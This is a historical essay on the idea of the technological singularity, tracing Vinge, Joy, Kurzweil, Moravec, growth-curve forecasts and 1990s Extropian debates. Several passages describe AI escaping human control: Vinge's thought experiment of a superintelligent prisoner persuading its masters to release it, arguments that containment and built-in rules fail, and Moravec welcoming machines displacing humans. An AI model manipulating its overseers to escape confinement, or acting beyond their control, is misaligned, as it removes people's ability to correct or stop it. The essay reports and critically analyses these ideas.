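Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the popular science magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* lists this piece as the earliest use in print that its contributors have found.

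In the passage printed there, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a point nobody can see past, which he compares to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He presents this partly as a professional problem for novelists. He writes that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. Vinge says that people will not understand the new world but leaves open whether they will suffer in it, so this report labels the passage neither a warning nor a promise.

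### Thirty years from 1993

Vinge wrote the longer version for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he listed four ways in which intelligence greater than human might arrive:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, perhaps together with its users, wakes up as a single intelligence.
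- People become so closely linked to computers that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Having several possible routes to superhuman intelligence made Vinge more confident that it would arrive, since one could succeed where another failed. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. He argued that once a superhuman intelligence drives progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still greater intelligences, at ever shorter intervals. This is Good's loop, except that it may start with an enhanced person instead of a machine.

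Vinge expected the breakthrough within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, but in December 2026 his range of dates still had four years to go. By then leaders of AI companies were announcing the singularity, so a date before 2030 no longer looked eccentric. Their announcements can't settle whether he was right, because his test was whether intelligence greater than human was driving progress.

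He also wrote that if his forecast failed, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the world would be left with very powerful computers that never woke up. He returned to that possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 2026 AI companies were racing to automate this kind of design work, so his forecast looks much more plausible than the alternative.

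Vinge was less accurate about how superhuman intelligence would arrive. He thought that enhancing people was very likely much easier than building pure AI, and that the internet might become superhumanly intelligent before anything else did. But the companies whose leaders now talk about the singularity are trying to build AI.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that led the masters to open the door.

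Muehlhauser's timeline lists this as a new argument in 1993, but Good's machine had already got rid of its operators by giving them advice. Vinge added speed to the argument. He regarded a fast human-like mind as only "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in kind, so comparing it to a prisoner in a house understates the problem.

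The thought experiment assumes that the masters keep taking advice. They could refuse, or ask only questions whose answers they can check, and thinking faster doesn't by itself give a prisoner more facts about the outside world. Vinge answers with his argument about competition, that masters who ignore their machine get little out of it and rivals who listen to theirs will overtake them. He made the same objection to building strict rules into the machine's mind, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them.

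Vinge applied the argument to governments too. Even if all of them were in "deadly fear" of the singularity, he wrote, work towards it would continue. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it only ensures that "someone else will get them first". Cade made the same argument about governments in 1966, and Vinge's version covers everyone who competes. The argument rests on incentives, and Vinge didn't examine any case in which rivals had agreed to hold back.

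Since Vinge thought the event unavoidable, he looked for a better way to reach it and favoured what he called intelligence amplification. This approach starts from human minds, in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems, and lets people take part in the change. His suggestions included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and direct links between brains and computers, which he thought would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but admitted he couldn't show that it was. One reader of his draft pointed out that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, whereas a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

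### Which Vinge?

Optimists and pessimists both claim the 1993 essay, and both can find support in it:

| Part of the essay | What Vinge wrote | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence becomes possible | Warning |
| Prevention and confinement | Neither will work | Warning |
| How bad it could be | Extinction, or human-like minds kept as components of larger ones | Warning |
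| The avalanche | People start it, so they can influence how it begins | Conditional |
| Intelligence amplification | It may give people more options, with no guarantee of safety | Conditional |
| The best that people could ask for | People become their own successors, and immortality is achievable | Promise, offered as a wish |
| Ending | The new era is too different to be judged good or evil | None |

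Overall, the essay is a warning, though a less firm one than its abstract suggests. Vinge gives reasons for thinking that people can't prevent or contain the event, but he introduces the golden age with the word "suppose". He has doubts even about that, because a mind that lives for ever must keep growing or start to repeat itself, and he wonders what a mind that kept growing would eventually have in common with the person it used to be.

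Muehlhauser included the confinement argument in a timeline of ideas about catastrophe. Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, reprinted Vinge's essay in his online collection as *What is the Singularity?*, with an introduction that quotes the line about the human era ending. An optimist can accept that line if he expects people to become something better. Vinge seems to have disliked the gloomier reading. In remarks preserved by Elon University, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that his own vision was "very narrow" compared with the apocalyptic ones of the time. He claimed only that machines as clever as people would soon lead to cleverer ones, and that nobody could know what came next.

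A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. By spring 1994 another magazine, *Science Fiction Eye*, had jokingly described excited talk of the singularity as the symptom of an illness, according to a quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. So science fiction readers knew the word well enough to enjoy a joke about it, though the quotation doesn't show how many of them shared the excitement.

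### Joy turns the optimists' forecasts around

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a wider public with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*. Markoff (2000) reported it as a break with a "customarily optimistic" industry. Joy wrote that his unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The book promised near-immortality to people who merged with machines. It also contained a passage arguing that people would drift into depending on machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but thought the argument had some merit.

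Joy built his case largely from the forecasts of people who looked forward to this future. He borrowed Moravec's comparison of humans with South America's marsupials, nearly all of which died out after competitors arrived from the north. Moravec thought robot industries could similarly bid up the price of energy and space until people could not afford to live, although taxes on the robots might support people for a long while. Joy also cited Kurzweil's estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a nearly one in two risk that it would not.

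Until 1999 Joy had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Advances in molecular electronics then persuaded him that this rate could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He thought this was enough to carry out Kurzweil's and Moravec's plans, and he wondered whether his own work was helping to build humanity's replacement. He rejected the consolation in Campbell's story, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

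Joy stressed the danger of self-replication, which is different from self-improvement. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a microscopic machine could copy itself. The copies wouldn't have to become more intelligent, and a microbe needs no intelligence at all. Much of his argument would therefore hold even if an intelligence explosion proved impossible. Good's loop appears only briefly, when Joy writes that an intelligent robot could soon make "evolved copies of itself".

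Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. Vinge had said that competition made this hopeless. Joy's counterexample was biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally. An international convention against them followed in 1972. The Americans had reasoned that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm their enemies.

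The example shows that a country can sometimes gain by holding back. It supports giving up robotics less strongly, as Joy partly conceded. Armies wanted biological weapons, but almost every industry wants better machines, and inspectors would have to check private companies on a scale nobody had tried. Despite its title, the essay is conditional, though close to a warning. Joy wrote that humanity's survival was "not yet decided" and that he remained optimistic people would face the problem.

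Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He wrote that he shared Joy's concerns, had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against people who thought the technology impossible. They disagreed about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil argued that nobody could abandon nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, because it was the result of countless separate projects to make things smaller. He also argued that a ban would deny treatments to the sick and leave dangerous knowledge to terrorists. Like Vinge, he thought a general halt was impossible, but he was much more hopeful about what would happen without one.

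Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and any replicator they did build would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He was reassured by the record of computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. His reply was conditional too, since he said people must work hard to realise the promise and manage the peril. But his safeguards deal mostly with things that copy themselves, and a secure server would not settle the question he began with, which was whether robots more intelligent than people would remain friendly.

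## Growth curves that made the singularity look like a date

Good's argument is conditional and gives no year for the explosion. Forecasters got their years by plotting something that had been growing for a long time, fitting a formula to it, and working out when it would reach a level that mattered. Anyone who trusts such a curve can take the event for granted and ask only when it will happen.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

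A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at regular intervals. If it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it passes 1,000 after a century and a million after two centuries, but it is finite in every year. An exponential curve also has no special point, because where it looks flat or steep depends on the scale of the graph. A forecaster who wants a date from it has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain.

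In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the size already reached, instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12½, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century, and the formula gives a date at which the size becomes infinite.

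### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known hyperbola in this history describes people. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted this formula, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

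N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

When t reaches 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, the formula divides by zero and the population is infinite.

They expected such a curve because people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster, whereas crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle. The mathematician Sarah Hart explains in *News just in* (Hart, 2026) that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think. Technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and the three authors expected it to do so for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

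| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population (UN estimates) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% |

For three decades the real population was slightly above the curve, and in 1987 Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, about when the curve overtook the real population.

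The last column of the table shows why the formula failed. The formula assumes that the growth rate keeps rising, but the real rate peaked at slightly over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The trend had held through two thousand years of wars, plagues and inventions, and ended without any of the shortages that pessimists had predicted.

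The exact day means little, because the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way and, according to Cohen, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the formula backwards, for fun, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. *Time* magazine nevertheless described von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, considers the paper tongue-in-cheek and more concerned with how a society could keep its population steady. Von Foerster's paper does propose a remedy for the growth it warns about, a "peoplo-stat", or control system, to hold families to slightly more than two children. People have since come close to that family size without it.

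In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) attributes the growth curve to a loop in which more people produce more technology, and more technology supports more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed. He suggests that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers without population growth.

### Turning money into researchers

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, had written equations for that conversion decades earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) he assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years because of the work of a fixed number of human researchers. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, it halves every two years. He used two equations:

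- **dc/dt = Rx.** The research community, c, starts at 1, its human size. It grows with the money spent on artificial researchers each year, R, multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys, x.
- **d(ln x)/dt = Ac.** The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the research community. Setting A at 0.1733 reproduces the four-year halving when only humans are working.

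As computers get cheaper, the same money buys more researchers, who make computers cheaper still. The equations combine to give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so any steady spending, however small, takes c to infinity at a finite date. If a year's budget would buy a second research community at the starting price, that date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

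Solomonoff thought that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million by 2025, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would bring the "infinity point" in about 2036. He didn't believe in the infinity itself, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought the research community could realistically grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also thought the machines would need a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to fifty years to develop, so his schedule was less certain than the dates suggest.

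He compared the result to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to large computers, in a single year. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects, but he wasn't certain that people would use this ability wisely. He made his predictions conditional, though he ended the paper by promising a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

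### Four years to infinity

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenage singularity enthusiast, condensed the argument to a few lines on the Extropians' mailing list, which Lorrey (1996) preserves in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, but that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the machines experience them. Each doubling speeds up the machines, so the next takes half as much calendar time. Hutter later analysed this series, in which computer power reaches infinity after four years.

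The hidden assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each one instead takes twice as much thinking as the one before, the machines' doubled speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is exponential, never reaching infinity. If the thinking required grows by half each time, the doublings take 2 years, then 1½, then 1⅛, and the whole infinite series fits into eight years. If it more than doubles each time, progress slows down. Whether growth reaches infinity by a fixed date therefore depends on how fast the problems get harder, which later models of AI research try to estimate. A chart of past computer speeds can't settle this, because human researchers, who were not speeding up, produced nearly all of those improvements.

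The series also leaves out every kind of waiting except thinking, such as the wait for new chip factories.

The economist Robin Hanson replied on the list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument. He returned to the subject in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hanson pointed out that we would hardly expect doubling the number of people in computer research next year to double the pace of improvement. This is also a good objection to Solomonoff's second equation, in which doubling the number of researchers does double the pace.

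The four-year countdown also has to start from a guess about when computers will match the brain. The version of Yudkowsky's essay that Hanson quoted gives a date of around 2035. Another version, quoted by the blogger Laurel Papworth, puts the singularity itself in 2021. Different guesses could therefore move the date by more than a decade without changing the reasoning. Yudkowsky later wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

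### Moravec prices a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried harder than most to estimate the computing power of a brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job resembles something robots already did:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
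2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec then plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, using data from 150 machines. The line curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would be straight. He concluded that home computers would have the power of a human brain before 2030.

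The third step assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. Moravec checked this assumption against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec had estimated for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec gave no separate evidence for that fraction.

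Moravec was unusually open about how his forecasts had changed. He listed them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004):

| Forecast made | Operations a second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988, in *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
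| 1999, in *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold in 25 years, and his predicted date moved from the 1980s to about 2030. He was much better at predicting prices. Grace (2015) found that hardware costs were still fairly close to the trend on his 1990s graph.

In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec wrote that his early plan, since abandoned, to spend billions of dollars on computers for one humanlike machine was implausible. It looks more plausible now than he thought, because AI companies spend far more than that on computers. They can afford to because they can copy a trained system as often as they like, an advantage both Solomonoff and Moravec had noticed.

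### "Bow out when we can no longer contribute"

Moravec expected these machines to replace people. He wrote in his synopsis of *Robot* (*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*) that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did many others because he saw the robots as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and then "bow out".

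Before that, he thought, people could have a long and comfortable retirement. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) explains how. Robot companies pay taxes, which fund pensions, and voters lower the retirement age towards birth until nearly everybody has a pension. Robots cannot vote. Engineers build laws into the companies' software, and law-abiding companies act together against any that break the laws. Moravec admitted that the companies might find "creative interpretations" of these laws, and expected a period of adjustment to fix that. This assumed that people could still correct companies far cleverer than themselves, and his graph of computer prices was no evidence that they could.

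Moravec's book counts here as a promise because he welcomes the machine takeover it describes. The case is uncomfortable because a reader who believed every word but did not share his view of robots as family would expect a disaster, as Joy did.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil made the curve into a general law, which he presented in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and then at length in "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (Kurzweil, 2001). He argued that progress is exponential because evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to make the next. He added that success attracts money, which makes the exponential rate grow too. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the speed available for a given cost doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by 2001.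 He applied the law to technology as a whole and estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil's mathematics rules out a true singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, includes equations that reach infinity at a finite date, including one in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square. He rejected them because finite matter and energy can hardly produce infinite knowledge, and because his data fitted a double exponential, which is always finite. For him the singularity is a period when change looks infinitely fast to people who have not been enhanced.

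Kurzweil's dates are therefore thresholds that he chose. In the appendix, he projects that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain (10 quadrillion calculations a second, by his estimate) in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049. His two famous dates, 2029 and 2045, are also thresholds he chose, and nothing special happens to the curve in either year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that by 2029 AI will be able to do "everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates.

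### How the ending becomes a happy one

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says progress will "literally get out of our control", and that people will lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". Either remark would fit in a warning by Wiener. Kurzweil sees a promise instead because he makes further assumptions about people and machines.

The main promise is that people will merge with the new intelligence. If they add it to their own minds, they become superintelligent themselves, and nobody is left behind except by choice. But the falling price of computing is no reason to expect a merger. Computers can get cheaper and faster without being connected to anyone, and engineers may find unconnected ones easier to build.

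He also assumes that machine minds will resemble human ones because engineers will copy the brain's design, and he concludes that civilisation "will remain human". But copying how a brain works doesn't guarantee good aims, since many humans have had bad ones.

In this forecast, superhuman intelligences will be "transcendent servants" to people who refuse to merge, using a trivial part of their power to satisfy human wishes. This takes alignment for granted. Moravec had a very similar graph but expected the machines to outgrow their duties and the future to belong to the "wild" ones, so the difference between the two men's predictions can't have come from their data.

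### Chosen points, S-curves and chess

Critics have accused Kurzweil of choosing data points to suit his curve. The charge is strongest against his chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells, the use of fire and the World Wide Web. People remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list of milestones will seem to speed up towards the present. In his 2005 book he answered with fifteen lists drawn up by other people, which showed the same pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on Kurzweil's own choice of events, but all fifteen lists could share the bias towards recent ones. The charge is weaker against his computer data, because Moravec's separate set of 150 machines also shows faster-than-exponential growth up to the late 1990s.

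Another objection is that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a limit. Leitl (1996), replying to Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list, wrote that computing was "in the saturation zone already". He was wrong, as were the engineers of the mid-1970s who, according to Moravec, warned that chips had almost reached their limits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says a new one takes over when the old one runs out. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth in a series that began with mechanical calculators, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without stopping the wider trend. His reply is a reasonable account of the past, but it doesn't guarantee a sixth technology. Von Foerster and his colleagues had also noted that their curve had held through several technological revolutions, yet growth stopped following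 it for a reason unrelated to technical limits.

The most serious objection is that computing speed is not the same as intelligence. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, published a graph of the best chess programs' ratings, which rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence responds to computing power as chess ratings did, even exponential growth in hardware will produce only steady improvement.

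Chess ratings are logarithmic, though. Every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. The line also passed the best human player in 1997 and kept rising. The graph is good evidence against equating doubled speed with doubled ability, but weak evidence that machines will stay near the human level.

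Hanson asked Moravec a related question in a 1998 exchange of comments (Hanson and Moravec). Moravec blamed thirty years of slow progress in AI on researchers' computers, whose power had barely changed between 1960 and 1990. Hanson asked whether the field should then give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. He meant this as an objection, but AI companies have since done something like giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

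Kurzweil argued that scientists would get the software by learning how the brain works and copying it. Developers have so far made most of their progress instead by training very large neural networks on text and other data. These networks borrow a general idea from the brain, but developers didn't need brain scans to build them.

### The dated forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil forecast that by 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain, which he put at 10 quadrillion operations a second. In 2025, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do a few hundred trillion of the simple, low-precision operations that AI uses, roughly a thirtieth of that. Starting from his formula's figure for 2000, this amounts to one doubling about every year and a half. The doublings have not kept getting shorter, so the double exponential has failed. The same card passes Moravec's lower estimate of 100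 trillion, several years earlier than he forecast.

The forecast for 2029 is still open, and it looks far less eccentric than it did in 2005. If it comes true, it will be partly for reasons Kurzweil didn't give, since the leading systems run in huge data centres, not on $1,000 computers. "Everything that any human being can do" is also a demanding test. In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that a flood is slowly covering, with theorem proving and chess on the foothills and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He had the order roughly right, and the physical skills near the top may be the last obstacle to fulfilling the 2029 forecast.

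The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil expects by 2045 is much further behind. Brain implants help a small number of paralysed patients control computers, but they don't make anybody more intelligent. If machines overtake people before the merger, Kurzweil's happy ending will depend on machines that surpass people but still serve them.

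## The archives of the transhumanists, 1988 to 2013

Moravec and Kurzweil changed some of their dates over the years but went on expecting a good outcome, while some of their transhumanist readers stopped expecting one. The transhumanists argued with each other by email, and the surviving messages are dated, so anyone can check who believed what and when. The best-documented change is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He went from wanting the singularity as soon as possible to warning that it would probably kill everyone. Others on the mailing list worried before he did, and for several years he argued against them.

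### Optimists with a mailing list

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow, the pen name of the lawyer Tom Bell, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, a growth in order, intelligence and vitality. More's *Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times during the 1990s, included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". In 1990 he also wrote a definition of transhumanism, which he was still using more than twenty years later (More, 2013). He compares transhumanism to secular humanism, another philosophy of life that rejects faith and worship.

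In a cover story, The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached up. Members took cheerful new names. Max O'Connor, for example, became Max More.

The Extropians' mailing list opened in 1991, but its first years are missing from the public record. Muehlhauser, who collected the old posts, explained that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so publishing them would require everyone's permission. He said the private period ended in 1998, but when a reader pointed out that the archive held posts from 1996 and 1997, he replied that he had probably got the year wrong. That still leaves a gap of about five years. The evidence that the early Extropians were optimists comes from their magazine, their principles and visiting journalists, all of which show the group as it wanted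 outsiders to see it, so members may have been more worried in private.

Later documents survive partly by luck. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen lamented on another list that his first paper on the subject was lost. The novelist Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it the same day, so people can still read Clemmensen (1996), *Paths to the Singularity*.

### "Singularity-worship"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. The announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), *Sites*, recommended the essay to "all humans on the planet Earth" and gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he recalled how he had come to this view. He had read on page 47 of a library book by Vinge that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought that Vinge was right,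 and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

Two weeks after the announcement another member, Anders Sandberg, complained that many Extropians now saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". He thought this belief had no better support than belief in the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper. *Singularity-worship* (Forste, 1996) quotes and supports his message. Eric Watt Forste called the singularity "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" and added that even people who agreed on what the word meant did not agree on whether it would be "a Good Thing". The religious comparison lasted, and Hughes (2012), a history by a transhumanist, considers the Extropians and the singularity alongside older beliefs about the end of the world.

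Yudkowsky was defiant. He divided problems into those that people had to solve before the singularity and those they could leave until afterwards. The second group included whether the singularity was a good thing ("Almost certainly", he answered) and whether the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical ("of course"). People should make transhumans as soon as possible, he wrote, "and they'll handle everything else". He aimed part of this at "my good Lyle and More", so Max More was probably among the critics. He also quoted a critic, whom he did not name, who had warned of "cultishness, and passivity".

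The next day Yudkowsky gave his reasons for that "of course":

1. A mind with goals can ask what justifies each of them. Most goals serve some further goal, as crossing a room serves to fetch a tissue.
2. The chain ends in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied, and these have no justification at all.
3. A much more intelligent mind will question all its goals automatically, and will look for one that justifies itself.
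4. If such a goal exists, it is the same for everybody. A Power that finds it will let it override whatever goals its makers built in, and so will be ethical.

He added that if no such goal exists, human lives have no objective meaning either, and "ethically speaking" he did not care if the Powers ground people up "for spare atoms".

The argument fails at the fourth step, even if there is a single true morality. A mind can notice that nothing justifies one of its goals and keep the goal anyway, as people do with their taste for sugar. Yudkowsky partly saw this. Later that month, in a passage Hara Ra quoted back to him, he admitted that he couldn't disprove the idea of Powers not bound by ethics. Whether a Power followed the morality it discovered would depend on how far it could redesign itself. Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

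Peter McCluskey raised the possibility of hostile machines in the same week as the "of course". He wrote that a sudden transition made it easier to imagine one person deciding between a future of friendly beings and a future of hostile ones, and he found this motivating. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would find it paralysing and would probably ask their politicians to make sure it never happened. The oldest part of the archive that anyone can read therefore includes enthusiasts, sceptics and at least one person thinking about a bad outcome.

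### Hurrying out of fear

By 1998 the debate had become more orderly. Hanson thought most conversations about Vinge's idea ranged too widely to examine anything closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and the list discussed their comments for two weeks in September.

During those weeks a member who signed himself den Otter argued with Yudkowsky about whether to wait. Den Otter wanted people to enhance themselves gradually until some of them became superintelligent. He agreed that building an AI would probably be easier, but he cared more about "what's safer". He thought that anyone who built the AI first would have handed over control, whereas an enhanced person would have at least "a fighting chance". He considered some months or years an acceptable delay. Yudkowsky replied that enhancement was far too slow,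 since it would take at least a decade and had to start in infancy. He also thought that the first enhanced people would simply build an AI. Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about the method by then. In 1996 he had put AI last on his list of practical tasks because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design one.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could destroy the world. That December he explained to Paul Hughes why delay would not help. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that as technology improves, both a singularity and the end of the world become easier to bring about, until one person with nanotechnology could cause either. He thought a small trusted group could not hold the technology safely, because the work would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Slowing down, in his view, would leave the number of dangers the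 same and give people longer to blow themselves up. He concluded that all anyone could do was "open up the box and find out if we live".

Yudkowsky's argument for haste is close to Good's opening sentence of 1965, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It also has the same weakness, since it depends on how accurately the other danger is estimated. In March 1999 Yudkowsky put the most realistic date for a self-improving AI at 2020 and for nanotechnological war at some time before 2015, and gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it". No such war has happened and nobody has built the weapons he feared, so the danger he used to justify the rush was much further off than he thought.

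Replying to those figures, den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round. He considered a Power, which would be a god, more dangerous than nanotechnology in human hands, which he called "monkeys with fancy toys". He proposed moving to Mars for safety, and held that a rational person would delay the singularity at almost any cost "until he can transcend himself". His warning was selfish, since he had no objection to superintelligence if he was the one who had it.

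### Bostrom's objection

The most important exchange came in December 1998 between Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Bostrom doubted that superintelligence implies morality. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise what is good, but wrote that whether it is motivated to act on that knowledge "is a different question". He therefore wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives that placed a high value on human survival. The distinction between knowing what is good and being motivated to do it underlies what he later called the orthogonality thesis.

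Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If people told a machine to preserve human life but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep them alive for ever, forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. Any mistake in the original instructions would either cancel out or grow as the machine improved itself, and nobody could predict where a growing mistake would end. He saw a 1 per cent chance that built-in constraints could produce a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers and leave the moral decisions to it. He thought it would be immoral to make sure that the AI was kind to humans.

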